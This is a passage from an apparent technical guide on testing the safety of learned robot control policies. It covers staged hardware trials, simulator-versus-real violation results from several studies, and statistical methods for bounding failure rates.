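In the first stage, the policy receives live sensor readings while the motors stay off. The engineer feeds the same readings to the policy in the simulator's software and compares the two sets of commands, which should match almost exactly. A mismatch points to joints in the wrong order, a reversed sign, a wrong scale or a delay, any of which can make a well-trained policy dangerous. A wrong scale may be why SmolVLA kept colliding in the ROBOGATE simulator, and on a real arm the first of those collisions might have broken the gripper.

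Next, the robot moves where it can't strike or fall on anyone. A robot arm runs behind a fence, with nothing on its table. A walking robot hangs from a frame, first with its feet in the air and later with its feet on the floor and the rope slack. The engineer checks that every joint moves the right way, that nothing vibrates and that the stop button works. The rope makes it possible to test the stop button on a humanoid, which collapses when it loses power. But tests with the feet in the air don't measure balance, and once the feet are on the floor, even a slightly taut rope steadies the robot.

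The first free runs use low speed and a light load. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot at half speed has a quarter of the energy when it collides with something. Good results at this stage may not carry over to harder conditions, as with the bounding Go2 policy that did well only on a flat floor.

The fourth stage tests the robot across the full declared operating conditions, still with no people in reach. If the developer declares the robot fit for loads up to 5 kg and slopes up to 10°, it has to carry 5 kg up a 10° slope. Separate tests of the load and the slope could miss a failure that occurs only when they are combined, much as combined disturbances toppled ANYmal in simulation. At this stage, testers also trigger emergency stops mid-stride and recreate the most realistic failures from the simulator search.

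Contact tests come last because they deliberately cause the collisions that the other stages try to avoid. A force sensor or an instrumented dummy takes the person's place. ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for peak force and sustained force, so the tester records them separately. The sensor's mount has to yield about as much as the body part it represents, because a rigid mount produces a higher peak. A passive dummy can't show how the policy reacts to someone who steps aside or grabs the arm.

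### When to stop and when to move on

Testers need to write the stop rules before the first run, when no one has a result to protect yet. The table gives one possible set.

| Stage | Stop when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Motors off | Commands arrive late or differ from those in simulation | Commands match, and the stop signal gets through every time |
| Suspended or fenced | A joint vibrates, turns the wrong way or nears its end stop | Every joint follows its commands, and the stop works during motion |
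| Low speed and load | The robot falls, strikes something or passes a hardware limit | All planned runs finish without such an event, and engineers can explain any smaller violation |
| Full operating conditions | Any of the same events occurs, or a person enters the area | Violation rate and severity stay within preset limits in every condition |
| Contact | The force passes the limit for that body part, or the sensor fails | Peak and sustained force stay within their limits at the highest permitted speed |

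The number of planned runs depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. After a stop, the engineers keep the logs and look for the cause. If the repair changes the policy, the filter or their settings, testing starts again with the motors off.

A stop rule should end a trial before the robot is damaged. Shi and colleagues cut short their attack on the physical ANYmal, which protected the robot but made the outcome depend on their judgement that it was about to fall. A report should list such a run as an abort and give the reason.

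### What the robot can measure

Joint encoders measure angles directly and accurately. Torque is harder to measure because many robots estimate it from motor current, and gearbox friction makes the estimate inexact. If the error can reach 10%, the true torque could be 88 N·m when the estimate is 80 N·m, which would exceed the Franka's 87 N·m limit. A tester can allow for this error by applying a lower limit to the estimate.

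Measuring contact force usually requires an extra sensor. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) attached a contact sensor to a robot arm that had to push a bowl across a table without touching the table. The sensor read about 20 without contact and more than 500 with it. Their rule, written in signal temporal logic, required the end of the arm to stay above a set height whenever the reading was above 100.

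The rule's robustness score was about 80 in runs where the arm never reached the bowl, because the reading could rise by 80 before the height requirement applied. Runs where the arm pushed the bowl scored close to 0. Ranking the six policies by average robustness would therefore have favoured the one that missed the bowl most often.

Without suitable sensors, testers rely on human observers, as in the SO-101 pilot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the evaluator answer a list of yes-or-no questions during each run, including whether the robot collided with anything. In their pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 11 of 17 runs and had 2 collisions, while another succeeded in 4 of 23 and had none. An observer can reliably see a spatula hit a bowl but can't tell a 150 N push from a 250 N push.

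### Joint limits on a Unitree Go1

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) aimed to keep a policy trained only in simulation within a cost budget when it first ran on the real robot. For trials on the Go1, a small four-legged robot, the team chose joint limits as the constraint because they could measure joint positions without filtering or estimation.

Ordinary domain randomisation averages the cost over many simulated versions of the robot. That average can be lower than the real cost, because all the versions are approximations and the safe ones offset the unsafe ones. SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the versions disagree about what will happen next:

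$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is what version $i$ predicts for quantity $j$, such as a joint angle, at the next step. There are $n$ versions, and the engineer chooses the weight $\lambda$. Suppose four versions predict that the trunk will roll at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 rad/s. The variance is 0.005, so the penalty is negligible. During a stumble, they might predict 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 rad/s, with a variance of 0.625. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty for the stumble is more than half that for a real violation, even when no joint passes its limit. Training therefore moves the policy away from such states.

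As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget with the penalty included also meets it on the real robot. The proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the extra cost the sim-to-real gap could add, which nobody can confirm without data from the robot. Disagreement between simulators is also an imperfect guide to error. If every simulator uses the same wrong mass, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be small where it is most needed.

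In the trials, the cost was 1 on every step where any joint was beyond 75% of its limit. The team set the threshold this far inside the limit because the Go1's legs can hit each other before any joint reaches its end stop. They trained each kind of policy with five random seeds and gave every policy ten trials with the same sequences of walking and turning commands.

The SPiDR policies stayed within the budget on the real robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but far exceeded it on the robot. The result was the same with a different learning algorithm. The two kinds of policy lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the robot.

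The third method, RAMU, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU trained in a single simulated environment with its default settings, so it is a weak baseline. It might have transferred better with domain randomisation, according to As and colleagues, but they didn't test the combination.

In five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car, with motion capture measuring its position, SPiDR again met the budget and domain randomisation did not. Training with a stricter budget, a simpler remedy, lowered the cost measured on the real car. But even a training budget of zero left it above the limit, partly because the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that met that budget in simulation.

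### Shank collisions and foot scuffs

Predictive Safety Curricula (PSC) changes which situations the robot practises and leaves the reward unchanged. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, train a second network to predict the future safety cost from the robot's current state. The cost covers steep tilting, legs folded close to the body, and contact on the thighs or shanks. The network predicts 32 points of the cost's distribution, and the training program averages the two highest to estimate how bad the worst outcomes could be. It then sends the simulated robots more often to terrain where this estimate is high, and replays random events, such as pushes, from risky episodes.

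For the hardware test, an ANYmal-D crossed a step 25 cm high and 40 cm deep at a commanded 0.7 m/s. The team compared PSC with a standard curriculum and another that favours terrain on which the robot's return is changing fastest. They trained each method with three seeds, and the robot made 100 one-way crossings per seed, 900 in total. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds.

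| Curriculum | Crossings with a shank collision, per 100 | Foot scuffs, per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7 ± 9.1 | 31.0 ± 24.6 |
| Learning progress | 29.0 ± 5.3 | 14.3 ± 1.5 |
| PSC | 10.7 ± 4.9 | 29.0 ± 9.6 |

PSC had the fewest crossings with shank collisions in all three seeds, 63% fewer on average than the learning-progress curriculum. But it had twice as many foot scuffs. The safety cost included shank contact but not foot contact, so the policy may have learned to hit the step with its feet instead of its shanks. If all contacts had been counted together, PSC and the learning-progress curriculum would have looked almost equal. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the robot. A scuff on a rubber foot probably does little harm, but it could cause a trip on a wet stair.

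Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested two stair-climbing policies, developed for the explosion-safe ANYmal-X, on 50 ascent-descent pairs each.

| Outcome | Standard curriculum | PSC |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a shank collision | 33 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Separate shank collisions | 41 | 0 |
| Foot scuffs | 14 | 7 |
| Completed pairs | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The completion rates are almost identical, so measuring success alone would have shown no meaningful difference between the policies. Average success rates in simulation were also close, at 86.7% for policies trained on the standard curriculum and 87.8% for PSC. The two policies climbed at effectively the same speed, so the PSC robot did not avoid collisions by slowing down.

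The stair comparison tested only one policy of each kind, so it can't show how much the result varies with the training seed. All the researchers work for ANYbotics, which makes the robots. They counted contacts by hand from recordings and ran the policies one after another instead of alternating them. Drift in the equipment is very unlikely to explain a difference of 33 to 0, but it could have contributed to the smaller differences on the open step.

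### Rules for a Franka arm, and when it breaks them

*MANIGUARD* provides the most direct comparison of simulated and physical violations. It gives a Franka arm 200 household tasks in six families, each with its own safety rule.

| Family | What the robot must do | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Take an object from a crowded table | Never drop or topple anything; in some tasks, never spill a liquid |
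| Cabinet | Put an object in a drawer | Never drop or topple the object or an obstacle in the drawer's path |
| Stack | Retrieve an object from a stack | Never drop or topple anything |
| Lid | Cap a container and move it | Keep it on the table until it has its lid; never drop it |
| Jar | Close a jar and move it | Keep it on the table until it is closed; never drop or tip it |
| Dusty | Clean a container, then pour food into it | Never touch or drop the food |

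The Lid rule reads

$$(\text{on table}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{capped}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{dropped}$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until". The container must stay on the table unless and until it has its lid. An ordinary "until" would also require the robot to put the lid on eventually, so a robot that never moved would break the rule. An object counts as toppled when it tilts by more than 45° in Clutter and Cabinet, 30° in Stack and Jar, and 15° if it holds liquid. A spill means that more than 15% of the liquid has left the container. The monitor lets the run continue after a violation, so success and safety remain separate results.

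A robot that touches nothing commits no violations, so the benchmark also records whether the arm made contact with a relevant object. The overall violation rate is the share of runs with contact multiplied by the violation rate within those runs. Training the model $\pi_0$ on safe demonstrations lowered its violation rate in runs with contact from 29.6% to 24.8%. But the share of runs with contact rose from 56.3% to 95.8%, so the overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. On a real robot, an early version of a policy may likewise look safer than a more capable later version because it makes contact less often.

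The monitor also records when the first violation occurs, as a share of the time left after first contact. The weakest policies broke a rule almost at once, with medians between 0% and 5%. In the Stack tasks, the median was 28% for the fine-tuned $\pi_0$ and 25% for the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$. A Stack run can last 210 seconds, so half of $\pi_{0.5}$'s first violations could come more than 50 seconds after it first touches something. A hardware trial that ended after a successful grasp would miss them. Dusty is an exception. Its rule forbids touching the food, and even the stronger $\pi$ models usually broke it on first contact.

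### How well simulated violations predicted physical ones

*MANIGUARD* tested three fine-tuned policies on one Clutter scene and one Cabinet scene, in simulation and on a real Franka. It shortened the Cabinet task to end once the drawer was open and its path was clear. Each policy had 30 runs with the usual scene and 30 with a changed one, in which either the target looked different or the objects were in new positions. The table gives the number of runs out of 30.

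| Scene | Policy | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, usual | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 18 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 15 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, usual | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
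| | $\pi_0$ | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 8 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Policies succeeded in 131 of 360 runs in simulation and 134 on the real arm, but violations rose from 46 to 123. Across the twelve rows, *MANIGUARD* reports that simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations. A developer could have used the simulator to choose the most capable policy, but its violation counts were almost useless for predicting violations on the real arm.

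The 0.88 correlation for safe success mostly reflects task completion. Only 4 of the 131 simulated successes contained a violation, so safe success in the simulator was nearly the same as success. On the real arm, 32 of 134 successes were unsafe.

Most of the extra violations came from the changed scenes. Based on the counts in the table, the correlation between simulated and real violations is 0.79 for the usual scenes and −0.80 for the changed scenes, where policies with more simulated violations tended to have fewer real ones. Each correlation is calculated from only six rows, so one unusual row can change it a lot. Still, the pattern suggests that testers should compare simulation with hardware again whenever the scene changes, even if the two agreed before.

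Some of the disagreement may come from how the team measured violations. The simulator's monitor used exact tilts and positions, while a human operator judged the physical runs, and the simulated and physical scenes matched only approximately. The operator might have counted a hard knock that tilted a cup by 30°, which the monitor would have ignored. The simulator also has a grasping-assistance setting that would make drops rarer when on. The physics engine may therefore be responsible for only part of the low correlation.

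None of the seven policies in the full benchmark broke the Clutter rule in a total of 5,775 simulated runs, yet the real arm broke it in 57 of 180. This makes the simulation result suspicious, and the first thing to check would be the monitor. An engineer could knock over a cup in the simulator and see whether the monitor records it.

### Why agreement on success is not enough

Success usually depends on where things end up, so the robot can make an error and still succeed, but a safety violation counts whenever it happens. Suppose a gripper can still grasp a mug when it arrives 2 cm off target, and in simulation it passes 1 cm from a glass on the way. If the real gripper is off by 1.5 cm towards the glass, it still grasps the mug but knocks the glass over. The simulator would have correctly predicted success but missed the violation.

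*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes similar cases, including a policy that still places objects accurately on hardware but exceeds its force limits, and another whose safety interventions come too late. Studies that validate simulators often compare only success, so they can miss such cases. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates on two tasks, with only three policies per task. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also checks whether the same changes to a scene cause failures in simulation and on the real robot, but its basic measurement is still the success rate.

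Safety rates can also transfer from simulation to a real robot better than success rates. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials with a Jackal, a small wheeled robot that had to keep its distance from obstacles in a laboratory matching the simulated layout. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the robot, while the safety rate was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the robot. A simulator can predict clearance from obstacles without modelling contact forces, and training had made the policy cautious.

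How well simulation results transfer to the robot probably depends a great deal on the type of limit. Results for distances in a familiar room transferred well, but those for toppled objects transferred badly. Joint torque also seems to transfer badly, because the unfiltered H1 policy broke its torque limits about three times as often on the robot as in simulation. Testers should therefore compare simulation with hardware separately for every limit.

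### Keeping the trials fair

Small changes in a laboratory can greatly affect a learned policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from four starting arrangements, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all 8 runs from the same arrangements. The team noticed the change only because they had recorded the starting arrangements and could repeat them. They recommend using markings on the table, or a transparent overlay of an earlier camera image, to put each object back in its place.

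Testers also have to define a violation before the runs. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate and tip the cup over on the table. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. They suggest that the task's designer should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, to expose gaps in the wording. For a safety trial, the written plan should also specify the policy file, the limits, the number of runs and the stop rules.

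When a trial compares policies, the order of the runs can bias the results. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator sets up one starting arrangement and runs every policy from it in random order before moving to the next, so changes in lighting, wear and attention affect all the policies about equally. The operator also doesn't know which policy is running. This is especially useful when the operator holds the stop button, because someone who distrusts the new policy may press it sooner. If a run ends in a hard collision, the team should inspect and recalibrate the robot before continuing, or the damage will count against whichever policy comes next.

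*RoboArena* (2025) uses a looser design that suits tests across several institutions. Evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies without knowing which is which, and report which did better. The project combines many such comparisons into a ranking. The tests cover far more variety than one laboratory could, but the ranking is only relative, so the best policy may still be too dangerous to use.

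When a developer chooses a policy by its hardware results, those results overstate how well it performs. Suppose five saved versions of a policy each have a 10% chance of falling in any trial, and each gets ten trials. The chance that at least one version never falls is 88%. A developer who reports only that version will claim zero falls for a policy that falls in one trial out of ten on average. Ovinnikov and colleagues avoided this by testing the final version from each training run, without using hardware results to select it.

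As and colleagues used hardware results to set SPiDR's penalty weight. Their procedure starts with the largest weight, which gives the most cautious policy, and lowers the weight until the cost measured on the robot comes close to the budget. Starting with the cautious policy is a sensible way to protect the robot, but the trials used to choose the weight can't also serve as an independent test of the chosen policy. That test needs new runs with new command sequences.

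Aborted runs can distort the result just as much. Suppose an operator stops 5 of 50 runs because the arm is swinging towards a glass, and the other 45 are clean. Leaving out the aborted runs gives a violation rate of 0%, while counting them as violations gives 10%. Without an operator, the rate would probably be between the two, because some of the swings might have missed. A report should give both figures and list every abort and every human intervention, including when someone steadied the robot or moved an object out of its way.

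## How many trials support a claim of safety

If a robot passes every trial, testers can put an upper limit on its failure rate, and that limit depends mainly on the number of trials. After 200 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%. To show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million hours, a single robot would have to run for more than three centuries without one. Some methods reduce the number of trials, but each relies on an assumption that the tester has to justify.

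### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a robot fails in each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 10%, the robot would complete 50 clean trials only 0.5% of the time, so a tester who sees 50 clean trials has good reason to reject 10%. For 95% confidence, the tester rejects every value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the upper limit:

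$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. "95% confidence" means that if many testers used this method, at most 5% would state a limit below the true rate. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero.

Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026) report a typical clean record for SafeMind, a controller for four-legged robots with a built-in safety filter that widens its margins when the robot is uncertain about the ground. They simulated 200 episodes of each of four emergencies: a 50 N push, a sudden loss of friction, 0.3 seconds without perception, and a 10 cm drop. The robot never failed, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for each emergency is $1 - 0.05^{1/200}$, or 1.5%.

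Pooling all 800 episodes lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.37%, but this limit applies only to an equal mix of the four emergencies. If every failure came from lost friction, the robot could still fail in about 1.5% of episodes with lost friction. Rival controllers failed in 3–8% of episodes under the same conditions, so the test is good evidence that SafeMind fails less often than they do, but much weaker evidence that its failures are rare.

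The limit also applies only to the event the tester counted. In the same 800 episodes, the robot violated a safety constraint in 1.07% to 2.38% of time steps, depending on the emergency. Zhang and colleagues counted failures by episode, and an episode with a brief violation could still pass.

Their hardware tests were much smaller, with 20 trials of 30 to 90 seconds per scenario. In one scenario, the robot had to stay at least 1.5 metres from a person, and it never came closer. With no breaches in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a breach is 13.9% per trial. The trials lasted at most half an hour in total, so the result is also compatible with about six breaches per hour.

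Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. For a robot that works continuously, a rate per hour is more useful, and machinery standards also classify safety functions this way. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of $t$ clean hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the upper limit on $\lambda$ is about $3/t$. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million clean hours, which is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 100.

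### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works for $k$ failures in $n$ trials. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With $k = 0$, this reduces to the earlier formula. For a two-sided interval, the tester replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and finds the lower limit from the probability of $k$ or more failures. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a safety claim, usually only the upper limit matters.

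In the pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the three policies had 0 collisions in 18 runs, 2 in 17 and 0 in 23. The upper limits on their collision rates are 15.3%, 32.6% and 12.2%. The two-sided interval for the policy with two collisions is 1.5% to 36.4%, so its true collision rate could be lower than that of either policy that had none.

Each failure makes a low rate more expensive to demonstrate. The table assumes that the tester fixed the length of the test in advance.

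| Failures | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Hours needed to show less than one failure per million hours | Robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.00 million | 342 |
| 1 | 473 | 4.74 million | 542 |
| 2 | 628 | 6.30 million | 719 |
| 3 | 773 | 7.75 million | 885 |

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend a tighter limit, which helps most in small tests. Their method adds a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating the limit. After 200 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes

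$$1 - \Big(\frac{0.05}{1-u}\Big)^{1/200}$$

With $u = 0$, the limit is the usual 1.5%, and with $u = 0.5$ it is 1.1%. If $u$ is above 0.95, the limit is 0%. The 95% guarantee still holds, because this happens in only one test out of 20. But a random draw would hardly justify telling a factory that its robot can't fail. The Clopper–Pearson limit is slightly looser, but it is the same for everyone who analyses the same data.

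Vincent and colleagues also give a limit for continuous measurements, which a tester could use for violation severity. With 200 trials, a standard version of the formula adds $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2 \times 200)}$, or 8.7 percentage points, to the observed share of trials above every threshold at once. If 4% of trials had a peak force above 150 N and none had one above 200 N, the true shares would be at most 12.7% and 8.7%. The 8.7% limit is much looser than the 1.5% from simple counting, but it lets the tester choose the force threshold after seeing the data, which would invalidate the simple count.

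### Trials that are not independent

The formulas assume that trials are independent, which is often wrong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, running each five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Since the arrangement largely determined the outcome, the 25 runs of each policy provide little more information about how it would perform from new arrangements than five runs would, one from each arrangement.

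One remedy is to count each arrangement or object as a single trial. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* when they tested how well a robot arm handles unfamiliar objects. They ran the arm from five starting positions with each object and used the average score as one result. Time steps within an episode should not be counted as separate trials either, because violations come in bursts. A 20-second episode at 200 decisions a second contains 4,000 steps but counts as one trial.

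Trials on a single robot similarly miss faults that only some robots have. Suppose one robot in ten leaves the factory with a loose sensor that will eventually make it fall. A tester who picks one robot has a 90% chance of getting one without the fault, and even 10,000 clean trials on it would not show whether the others have it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the robots have the fault, the tester needs 29 robots without it, because the chance of picking 29 such robots when 10% are faulty is $0.9^{29}$, just below 5%. Running all the trials on one day would likewise miss problems with heat, sunlight or worn batteries.

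If a developer plans to install one saved policy, only trials of that policy are relevant, but a claim about the training method needs policies trained from many seeds. The step-crossing test in Predictive Safety Curricula used three trained policies for 300 crossings, so its sample size for a claim about the method is closer to three than to 300.

### Different conditions and updated policies

A confidence limit applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the trials. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, so its success rate under those conditions was at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50. A buyer who saw only the first result would be badly misled about how the policy performs when another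 red object is present.

People are also poor at guessing which changes matter. In simulations by the same team, changing the colours of a can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while changing the colour of a cube hardly affected another. Testers therefore need to sample from the full range of declared operating conditions, roughly as often as the robot will encounter each one.

Conditions can change during a test without anyone noticing. The shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before a laboratory reorganisation and in none of 8 afterwards. The intervals for its success rate, 41–85% before and 0–37% after, don't overlap, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Combining the runs would have given 13 successes in 28, which doesn't represent the policy's performance either before or after the reorganisation.

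An updated policy needs its own trials. This is manageable for a 1% limit on the failure rate, since 299 simulated runs take little time and 299 hardware runs take perhaps a week or two. For a limit of one failure per million hours, it is close to impossible. If a developer updates the policy every month, about 4,100 robots would have to run day and night to collect 342 robot-years before the next update. The developer could count hours from earlier versions only by arguing that the update can't have affected dangerous behaviour, which is plausible for a new status light but not for a retrained neural network.

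### Stopping early without cheating

Each number of trials in the table is valid only if the tester chose it beforehand, and testers are often tempted to add trials after a disappointing result. Suppose a robot's true failure rate is exactly 1%, and a tester runs 299 trials to try to show that it is lower. The robot has a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 473 trials, the number in the table for one failure, the chance of wrongly passing the robot rises to 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 trials, raises it to 9.3%.

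Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found the same problem when comparing two policies. They took a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials and reran it each time new results arrived. The test wrongly indicated a difference more often than its stated error rate allowed.

A sequential test allows for repeated checking from the start. In the classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, the tester compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. Take 1% as the unacceptable rate and 0.1% as the rate the developer hopes for. The tester keeps a running score:

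$$S = (\text{clean trials}) \times \ln\frac{0.999}{0.99} \;+\; (\text{failures}) \times \ln\frac{0.001}{0.01}$$

Each trial without a failure adds about 0.009 to $S$, and each failure subtracts 2.3. The robot passes when $S$ reaches $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the tester checks $S$ after every trial.

With this flexibility, a robot that never fails needs 332 clean trials to pass instead of 299, and a robot that fails once needs 586 clean trials in total. No valid test can pass a robot after fewer than 299 trials, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would still have a clean record too often. Sequential tests mainly save time on bad robots, since the tester can stop once a pass becomes unrealistic.

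Sequential tests save more trials when they are used to compare two policies. In STEP, a test developed by Snyder and colleagues, the tester sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of error. A program then calculates, for every possible pair of success counts, whether to choose the new policy, choose the old one or continue testing. It spreads the risk evenly over the test, so with a 5% risk and a maximum of 500 trials per policy, each step can add up to 0.01 percentage points of risk.

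In a towel-folding task on real robot arms, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. The STEP test would have identified the better one after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. Small differences take far more trials to detect. A policy that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when distracting objects were rare and in 59% of 100 when they were more common. STEP was inconclusive about whether the distractions mattered. If those were the true rates, Snyder and colleagues estimate that the maximum would need to be set at 500 trials per condition.

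Their cube-stacking comparison, run in simulation, most resembles a safety test because the success rates are so low. One policy succeeded in 0% of trials and the other in 3%. STEP needed 225 trials of each to tell them apart with a 1% risk of error, 32% fewer than the better of two existing sequential methods. Distinguishing a policy that violates a safety limit in 3% of trials from one that never does would be just as hard. A comparison shows only which policy is better, so a developer still needs a separate upper bound on how often the better policy fails.

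### Testing dangerous conditions more often

If failures happen mostly in rare conditions, a tester can create those conditions deliberately and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{failure in trial } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

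Suppose a robot falls in 5% of runs on a wet floor and never falls on a dry one, and one ordinary run in 1,000 is on a wet floor. The overall fall rate is 1 in 20,000, so a tester would need about 200,000 ordinary runs to see ten falls. If the tester does half the runs on a wet floor, about 400 are enough. To recover the ordinary fall rate, the tester gives each fall a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Ten falls then give $10 \times 0.002 / 400$, which is again 1 in 20,000.

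The result depends directly on $p(x)$. If one real run in 100 is on a wet floor, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Badithela and colleagues describe earlier work that used importance sampling in simulation to assess a self-driving policy. They warn that its guarantees can be biased because it is hard to model how often real conditions occur.

The method also assumes that the tester knows where the failures are. A single fall on a dry floor would have a weight of 1.998 and raise the estimate from 0.005% to about 0.5%. The 200 clean runs on dry floors don't rule out such falls, since on their own they only limit the dry-floor failure rate to 1.5%. Importance sampling can therefore estimate well how much known hazards contribute to the failure rate, but a firm limit on the total rate still requires many ordinary runs or a strong argument that ordinary conditions are harmless. An adversarial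 search can suggest which conditions to oversample, but the failures it finds can't go into the formula unless the tester knows how likely the search was to pick each condition.

Splitting, another rare-event method, divides a failure into stages. Suppose the robot leans past 10° in 1% of simulated runs. The tester saves those states and restarts the simulator from them many times, and the robot leans past 20° in 10% of the restarted runs. The tester then restarts from the 20° states, and the robot falls in 10% of those runs. The estimated probability of a fall is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 10,000, and each stage needs only a few hundred or a few thousand runs. But splitting requires a simulator that can restart from any state, so it can't be used on hardware. It would also miss a fall that happens without a gradual lean, such as one caused by a snapped leg.

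### Combining simulated runs with hardware runs

Importance sampling and splitting make simulation more efficient, but they don't correct the simulator's errors. Badithela and colleagues do this with a small number of paired runs, in which the robot attempts the same scenario in simulation and in reality. If $f_i$ is the simulated result and $Y_i$ the real one, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{additional simulated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{average difference in the pairs}}$$

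Suppose a robot violates a limit in 9% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 scenarios run both in simulation and on the real robot, it violates the limit 4 times in simulation (8%) and 7 times in reality (14%). The difference is 6 percentage points, so the estimated real violation rate is 9% + 6%, or 15%. This estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased, provided that both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution.

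Its precision depends on whether the simulator predicts violations in the right scenarios. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

and hardware runs alone have a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. With many simulated runs, the second term almost vanishes, so the simulator helps only if $Y - f$ varies less than $Y$ does. The table compares two simulators that have the same totals in the example.

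| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of hardware runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hardware runs alone | 14% | 4.9 points | 50 |
| With a simulator whose 4 violations all recur in reality | 15% | 3.5 points | About 100 |
| With a simulator whose 4 violations occur in other scenarios | 15% | 6.6 points | About 27 |

The first simulator improves the estimate as much as 50 extra hardware runs would. Using the second makes the estimate worse than ignoring it would, and running it a million times would not help.

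Badithela and colleagues tested policies on a real Franka arm, scoring each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. For one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate but tested on other objects, simulated and real scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Combining 60 paired results with 700 additional simulated ones narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. On average, adding simulated results meant that over 25% fewer real trials were needed to get an equally narrow interval than with hardware testing alone.

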